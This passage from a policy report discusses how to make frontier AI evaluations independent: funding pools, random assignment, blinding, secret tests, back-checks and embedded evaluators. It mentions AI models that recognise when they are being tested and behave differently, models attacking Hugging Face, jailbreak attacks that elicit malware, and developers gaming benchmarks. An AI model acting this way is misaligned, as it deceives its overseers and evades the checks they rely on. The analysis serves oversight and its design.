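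To illustrate the size of that incentive, suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $500,000 on each contract, and the developer rehires it 90% of the time after a favourable report but only 50% of the time after a critical one. A critical report costs the evaluator an expected $200,000 in profit on the next contract alone, even though no payment depends on any finding. This loss would disappear if somebody else chose the next evaluator regardless of the report's conclusion.

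### The trial in Gujarat

Economists have tested this remedy on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant, measured its pollution and reported to the state's pollution board. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try an alternative. They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for a reformed system that ran for two years, while the others continued as before. At the reformed plants, the researchers changed several things together:

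- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when 59% did. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time were also more truthful at the reformed plants. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reporting.

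Plants under the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure. If pollution follows a bell curve, the average plant under that system was cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old one. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, which probably had the most to lose from an honest report. In 2015 Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment for its audits.

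The trial supports taking both appointment and payment away from the company under inspection. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to know how much each one contributed. Random assignment alone might do little if auditors could still invent readings without anyone checking.

An AI evaluation is also harder to repeat than a factory audit. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers. A second AI evaluator needs the same version of the model, the same tools and a record of what the first one did, and even then two honest experts may read the results differently. The auditors in Gujarat often reported false numbers, whereas an AI evaluator's bias may show in how hard it looks for problems or how it describes a borderline result. A back-check would catch a half-hearted search only if the second evaluator were free to try its own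 tests.

Where tests are repeatable, checking a sample can be an effective way to detect misreporting. If a regulator secretly picks 20% of an evaluator's tests to run again, and the evaluator has misreported five results, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will be checked (1 − 0.8⁵).

### A pooled fund

The nearest equivalent for AI is a fund, proposed by Koivula and Tlaie, that developers would pay into and an independent non-profit would spend. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which came to between $10 million and $50 million per company on the figures they used in 2025. Five companies would therefore provide at least $50 million, five times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. The non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, and would move each one to a different developer after a set period.

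Kalkar and colleagues give a more detailed proposal, in which the law would compel companies to pay in advance. One public or non-profit body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would hold the money and assign the work. Evaluators would submit a plan for each evaluation, and a committee would compare prices only among technically adequate plans. The developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

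The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages, such as collecting data or delivering the evidence. They would earn nothing extra for a favourable result. They would also earn nothing extra for finding more failures, because a bounty for each one would give them a reason to call trivial problems serious. The fund would also reserve money for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto.

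Existing institutions use parts of this design, and Kalkar and colleagues draw on several of them.

| Institution | Who pays | What protects its judgement | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees auditors of listed companies | Listed companies and brokers, by law | A public agency approves its budget and fees | It needs legislation |
| Expert reviews ordered by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm under review | The regulator can appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer instead |
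| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about online content | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends early | Meta decides whether to add more money |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate committees oversee and review the research | It produces research, not certificates |

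A voluntary fund would share the Oversight Board's weakness, because its largest contributors could leave after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. This might start the fund quickly, but the first administrator would owe its position to the companies it was supposed to restrain. A law like the one Kalkar and colleagues want would take longer but give the fund a firmer basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

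Even a compulsory fund would have problems. Every evaluator would depend on one customer, the administrator, who could respond to political pressure by favouring evaluators that reached convenient conclusions. Published rules and random assignment would make such favouritism harder. Bidding could also take too long. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months on average, so a three-week bidding process would use up about a third of the time between releases. To save time, the administrator could approve a group of evaluators in advance and draw one at random when a model is ready.

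Evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want both sides to agree on access before a review begins, so that the developer cannot restrict it when the evaluator finds something worrying. They also warn that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the evaluators' independence. A pooled fund would therefore work better with a legal right of access. Without that right, a developer could still stop a critical evaluator from doing its job, even if it could not cut the evaluator's income.

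### Licensed verifiers chosen by developers

American lawmakers have mostly preferred a different scheme, in which the government licenses private verification organisations and developers choose among them. It is based on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them. A regulator can lose its licence if its clients don't achieve those outcomes.

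The scheme's main attraction is that officials would not have to write detailed technical rules for systems that the companies understand better. A private regulator could change its tests as soon as it learned of a new danger. Competition would also let a developer with an unusual but safe design look for a verifier that understood the design.

Several states have begun to build such a system. California passed SB 813 in September 2026, which lets a state agency recognise verification organisations but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut's pilot allows up to five such organisations. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

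*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the legal think tank LawAI also published, points out that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if officials recognised the leniency, and catastrophic failures are too rare to reveal it in time. To detect it, the government would need to repeat some of the tests or pay someone else to do so.

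*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would apply government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would be a further improvement. It would keep the private verifiers and their technical variety but end their competition for clients, which would also reduce the pressure to be efficient. Developers could still report slow or incompetent work to the body that grants licences.

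### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers' alternative is to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have to pay if an AI system caused harm, so it would have more reason to assess the risk accurately than a verifier that earns the same fee whether or not it is right. The insurer could hire its own evaluators, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst.

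Boiler insurance is an encouraging precedent. Koivula and Tlaie report that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and that this association grew into the testing organisations now known as TÜV. Boiler explosions were frequent enough for insurers to learn which faults caused them, and each damaged only a limited area.

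An AI catastrophe could have neither of these features. Insurance stops being a good guide to safety when the possible damage far exceeds the cover. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 billion, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The insurer expects to lose $5 million, while society expects to lose $100 million. A safeguard that halves the risk would save the insurer $2.5 million and society $50 million. If the safeguard costs $10 million, the insurer would not offer a large enough discount to make it worth buying, even though it would save society five times its cost.

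Liability law would also have to make developers responsible for the harm, as Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge. Otherwise the insurer might never have to pay. Some insurers already seem reluctant to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude such risks from their policies. If few companies offer cover, developers may have to accept whatever terms they can get, but if many do, insurers may compete for a handful of very large clients by asking fewer questions.

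Insurers can have conflicts of interest too. The official who wrote the damaging letter about Hydrolevel, for example, worked for an insurer whose owner soon bought Hydrolevel's rival. A rule on ownership would therefore have to cover insurers and the evaluators they hire.

Insurance would probably work best alongside a pooled fund. The fund would pay for tests of catastrophic dangers, and insurers would deal with frequent, limited harms such as leaked customer data, where they learn quickly from claims.

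### Whether strict rules leave enough evaluators

Strict rules could exclude many of the people best able to do the work. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. She cites an outside investigator of the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, whose staff took part, said that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

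A neutral evaluator with poor skills can do more harm than a skilled one with a moderate bias. In the earlier worked example, unsafe systems scored 2 points higher than safe ones on average, and a stake of 0.5 in failing rivals raised the public's losses from errors by about 12%. If a neutral but less skilled evaluator runs a weaker test, in which the gap is only 1.5 points, those losses rise by about 43%. The skilled evaluator does as much damage only when its stake reaches about 0.75. At a stake of 1, however, it fails every rival, and the public's losses are more than three times those under a skilled neutral evaluator.

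These figures are a reason not to insist on independence whatever the consequences, but a regulator seldom has to choose between a rival developer and a novice as a certifier. It can bar developers from owning certifiers without excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer. The rules for organisations can be strict because a new organisation can hire experienced people, but it would have nobody to hire if the rules disqualified those people too.

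Rules for individuals need more care, since all the frontier developers compete with one another. If former employees of one developer are also barred from evaluating its competitors, they can't evaluate any frontier model. Suppose an evaluator has 20 specialists, including two who recently left each of four developers. Barring those eight only from assessing their former employers leaves 18 people for each assessment, while also barring them from assessing competitors leaves 12.

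When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman cites this compromise as a better standard than AEF-1's. Under the same rule, the evaluator in the example could let 12 people decide and still hear from six others. This would not remove all bias, since a persuasive colleague can influence the vote, but the evaluator would keep most of its expertise.

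A regulator can also increase the supply of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would use part of their fund to train evaluators and help new organisations enter the field. They would license each organisation for particular kinds of work and let specialists work together under one organisation that remains accountable. A small biology laboratory could then test for dangerous biological skills without knowing anything about hacking. Kalkar and colleagues' own organisations might benefit from this system, but the reasoning is sound, because few evaluators will ever be good at everything.

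Random assignment also needs enough evaluators. If only three qualified and a developer released six models a year, each evaluator would assess that developer about twice a year. The developer and its evaluators would soon know each other well, and an evaluator might soften its findings to keep the relationship pleasant. Until there are more evaluators, the regulator will have to rely more on back-checks, perhaps with help from governments abroad.

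## Dividing the work of testing between developers and outsiders

Independent evaluators will probably be scarce for some years, so a certifier will want help from the companies that build frontier models. It can accept that help and still make the final decision itself if it splits certification into five tasks and sets rules for what a rival developer may do in each.

| Task | What a rival can contribute | What it should not control |
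|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Evidence about which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards cost | The pass mark, or which models count as "frontier" |
| Writing tests | Questions, attack methods, software | The final choice of tests |
| Running tests | Computing power, engineering help, reports of faults | How many attempts each model gets, or the only record of the results |
| Interpreting results | A written argument that the model's maker can answer | The finding of how serious a fault is |
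| Deciding | Nothing further | The verdict, its timing or the appeal |

A regulator should fix the threshold before anyone tests the models it will apply to, as a dispute about Anthropic's models shows. In August 2026 the company told the public in a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report called it plausible that the factor was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. More technical skill would not settle whether 1.97 counts as 2, so someone without a stake has to decide in advance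 how to treat an uncertain estimate near the threshold.

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, to be as dangerous as possible in order to see what a criminal could do with it. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods instead. It changed the experiment in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Such a review is a sensible fallback, but the reviewers could judge only the experiments OpenAI had run. When a rival's model is being tested, a developer could lend its hardware while a neutral evaluator directs the work.

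### One model from submission to appeal

Suppose a start-up submits a model called Heron and deposits its weights in a secure facility. The certifier records a digital fingerprint of the weights so that nobody can swap the model later. The certifier draws an evaluator at random from an approved list, and the start-up finds no conflict of interest to object to.

Under a standard the regulator published months earlier, a model may give usable help with at most 1% of a secret set of 2,000 malware requests, and no single attack may get such help more than half the time. Heron helps with 14 of the requests, or 0.7%, so it meets the first condition.

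A larger rival then sends in an attack that worked 32 times out of 40. The evaluator repeats it, and it works 30 times out of 40, so the fault seems real whatever the rival's motive. The evaluator also tries the attack on the rival's own model, where it works only three times. The rival presumably checked this before sending it in. The evaluator therefore spends as many hours attacking the rival's model as the rival spent on Heron, and finds a different attack that works 26 times out of 40.

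A panel with no ties to any frontier developer reads both companies' arguments. It refuses to approve Heron until the start-up blocks the attack, and gives the rival 30 days to fix its own model.

The start-up appeals because much of the malware in those 30 replies does not run. A second evaluator, who has not seen the first one's marks, runs the code and finds that only 12 programs work. Heron's true rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, so it passes. The evaluator then has to recheck the rival's 26 replies in the same way. The certifier publishes both sets of results with its reasons.

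Each step would need a deadline. Otherwise the rival could hold Heron back for months by sending in a new attack every week.

### Hiding whose model it is

Testers find it harder to favour a company if they do not know whose model they are judging. A certifier can replace names with codes, delete sentences in which a model names itself, and pass requests through a neutral relay. It can also mix Heron's transcripts with those of models it has already certified, because a tester who sees only one model can easily guess its maker.

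A model's style is harder to hide. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal remained after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. Rewriting can also destroy evidence that a tester needs, such as the original wording of a flattering answer.

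Blinding should therefore work better on people, who mostly react to names, than on a model grader that responds to style without recognising it. Certifiers can measure how well blinding worked by asking graders afterwards to guess each model's maker. If graders choose among five equally likely makers and are right 60% of the time, the certifier should not describe its tests as blind.

### Keeping the tests secret

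A developer that knows the test questions can fix its model's answers to them without making the model safer. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of all harmful requests, and a 100-question test allows at most eight dangerous answers. If the developer has seen 30 of the questions and fixes every dangerous answer among them, the model will give about seven dangerous answers instead of ten, and will pass.

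Even a well-meant partnership can give one company an advantage on a test. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch held some problems back as a check. OpenAI may well have kept the agreement, but its competitors had to take the same test without having seen the problems.

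If developers help write the tests, the certifier can score each developer's model without the questions that developer wrote. With 50 questions from each of four developers and 200 from outsiders, every developer would face 350 questions it had not written. The certifier can also compare results on outsiders' and rivals' questions. If a model fails 4% of the outsiders' questions and 20% of its rivals', it may have a real weakness that only experts thought to test, or the rivals may have written their questions to make it fail.

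Test questions are hard to keep secret because a closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can read every question as it arrives. OpenAI offers some evaluators "zero-data retention", a promise not to store what they send. That may be enough between partners, but a certifier would want something it could check. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, even when the questions are new to them.

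### Testers with opposite interests

A certifier can also have two evaluators with different sponsors test the same model, and it helps if their biases are opposite. In the earlier worked example, the cut-off was 0.59 for a certifier that gains from failing a rival, 1.00 for a neutral one and 1.27 for a developer judging itself. If the two biased certifiers see the same scores, they agree on about 83% of systems, and the neutral one would always agree with them, so a neutral judge has to decide only the remaining 17%.

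This is an argument for hearing from both the maker and its rival, as a court hears two sides. The argument works only if their interests are opposed. If two members of a joint industry body both gain from leniency, their agreement proves little. Both must also report the score honestly and slant only the verdict.

OpenAI's recent plans for outside testing do not provide this kind of duplication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September 2026 the company expected several assessors to examine different parts of its safety arguments according to their expertise. This allows a limited number of experts to cover more of the arguments, but if one assessor makes a mistake, no other is likely to notice.

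### Secret tests on secret weights

Developers do not want to share their model weights with evaluators, who do not want to share their tests either. Some processors can run the tests on the model without revealing the weights or the tests to the other side. They do this in a trusted execution environment, an area of encrypted memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The processor also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which software it has loaded.

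The developer and the evaluator first agree on a testing program and inspect it. The developer encrypts its model weights, the evaluator encrypts its tests, and both send them to the machine. They check the attestation to confirm that the sealed area contains only the agreed program, and then release their keys. The program runs the tests and outputs the scores, along with fingerprints of the weights and tests. Anyone who later doubts the result can compare the weights' fingerprint with that of the model on sale.

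In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype and used it to run common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The extra cost can be small on chips made for AI. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that protection slowed most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. At that rate, an evaluation that needed $100,000 of computing would cost up to $7,000 more. Some of these researchers work for Phala, which sells this kind of protection, but others can repeat the measurement.

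The protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted a key that Intel's system uses to sign attestations, which let them forge attestations and so defeat the protection on Nvidia's chips too. The machine should therefore stand in a neutral building, not in the developer's data centre. Everyone also has to trust the chip maker's keys, and Nvidia has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Nvidia would probably lose far more than it could gain from a forged attestation, but a certifier should know about the tie.

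A genuine attestation proves which tests ran on which model, but the tests may still have been poor. OpenAI's researchers found grading errors in Claude's jailbreak results by reading the answers, which nobody can do if the test releases only scores. A sealed test of a model on its own can also miss what it does as an agent using other software. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Secure hardware suits large sets of fixed questions much better than open-ended searches for new dangers.

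### How many verdicts to check

Back-checks made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, and a regulator can estimate how many it would need. Let f be the share of verdicts it checks, d the chance that a check exposes a false one, P the penalty and g the private gain from lying. Knowingly giving a false verdict brings no expected net gain when f × d × P is at least g. If the penalty is ten times the gain and checks always expose false verdicts, the regulator has to check one verdict in ten.

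Detection is seldom certain. If a check exposes only half of the false verdicts, the regulator has to check one verdict in five. If it exposes only one in ten, the regulator has to check every verdict. Below that rate, even checking every verdict is not enough unless the penalty goes up.

The size of the gain matters just as much. In the previous section's example, an evaluator expected to lose $200,000 in future profit by writing a critical report. If the regulator checks a tenth of the evaluator's verdicts and exposes half of the false ones it checks, the penalty for lying must be at least $4 million to outweigh that loss. Losing its licence would be enough if this cost the evaluator eight contracts worth $500,000 each. For a developer that gained $30 million when a rival was refused certification, the penalty would have to be $600 million. Few regulators could impose that for a single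 dishonest test, so it is easier to choose testers who have little to gain from lying.

The regulator should punish lies, not disagreement. In the worked example, a neutral certifier is wrong about 16% of the time, so two honest certifiers using separate tests would disagree about 27% of the time. A penalty of 5 for every disagreement would punish honest evaluators for bad luck, and they would soon learn to give the verdict they expected from the checker. Proving that an evaluator lied requires more evidence than a different result, such as altered records or proof that it never ran the tests it reported. The chance of catching a lie is therefore lower than the chance of spotting an error.

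Checks also have to include refused models, since a regulator that retested only certified ones would never find a model that was wrongly refused. Back-checks will not deter evaluators who sincerely believe their biased results, but a series of them could still show that an evaluator's results lean one way, and the certifier could then stop using that evaluator.

### Getting inside the companies

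Evaluators can test a model with published weights without anyone's permission, as METR did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. To test a closed model, they need the company's permission, and they increasingly want to see more than the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

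One outsider can also compare rivals without any of them seeing another's model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. METR confirmed that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The assessment weakens the claim that only a competitor has the skill to judge a frontier developer.

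In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks over the terms. They said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish, although both had recently promised to let reviewers work freely. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

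Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because a reviewer who works inside one company could take its methods to another. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but it would also have prevented METR's comparison of four developers.

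### What the evaluators may publish

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, with company equipment and workspace | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
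| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, records and employees, with a separate subject for each assessor |
| Control over findings | No veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories, and decides what falls within those | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
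| Telling readers about redactions | METR may disclose them and say whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic's terms give METR much broader access, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's terms vary between assessors. METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also relays a report that OpenAI considered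 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve Transluce's staff. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap if, as Apollo argues, danger can arise long before release. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company, but it is part of OpenAI's own structure.

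Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what Sam Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

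The terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything, and classed the evaluators' own work as OpenAI's confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of the new agreement.

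This right has already proved useful at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, since publishing research methods could make the race more dangerous. Readers cannot check it, but they at least know that the evidence is missing. If the verdict decided whether a model could be sold, a regulator or an appeal panel would need to read the unredacted report in confidence.

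### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR reports that Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and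 replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the public evidence does not show whose account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably say less to evaluators.

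AI companies could promise not to stop employees from talking to evaluators, as American law now requires of aircraft makers with their certification staff. The companies could also give employees a written list of what they may share. An outside body could review any dismissal that involved contact with an evaluator before the dismissal took effect.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

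A published warning does little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings in them. It judged that 179 of these met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding.

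Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. If they had fixed half of the 154 this way, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. The researchers could not distinguish an unannounced fix from no fix, and customers and regulators cannot either. Governments did little more than companies, with some effect on policy found for 40 of 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

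Outsiders sometimes change what a company says. After reviewing the research-automation section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which let readers see what had changed during the discussion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in other regulated industries. A certifier could keep each serious finding open until the developer had responded and an evaluator had tested the fix. Under its own principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when publication would give criminals a working attack, but the delay needs a limit. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days, then publish the flaw even if it has not been fixed. If a flaw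 is too dangerous to describe publicly, the certifier could instead announce after 90 days that the finding was still open and suspend the certificate.
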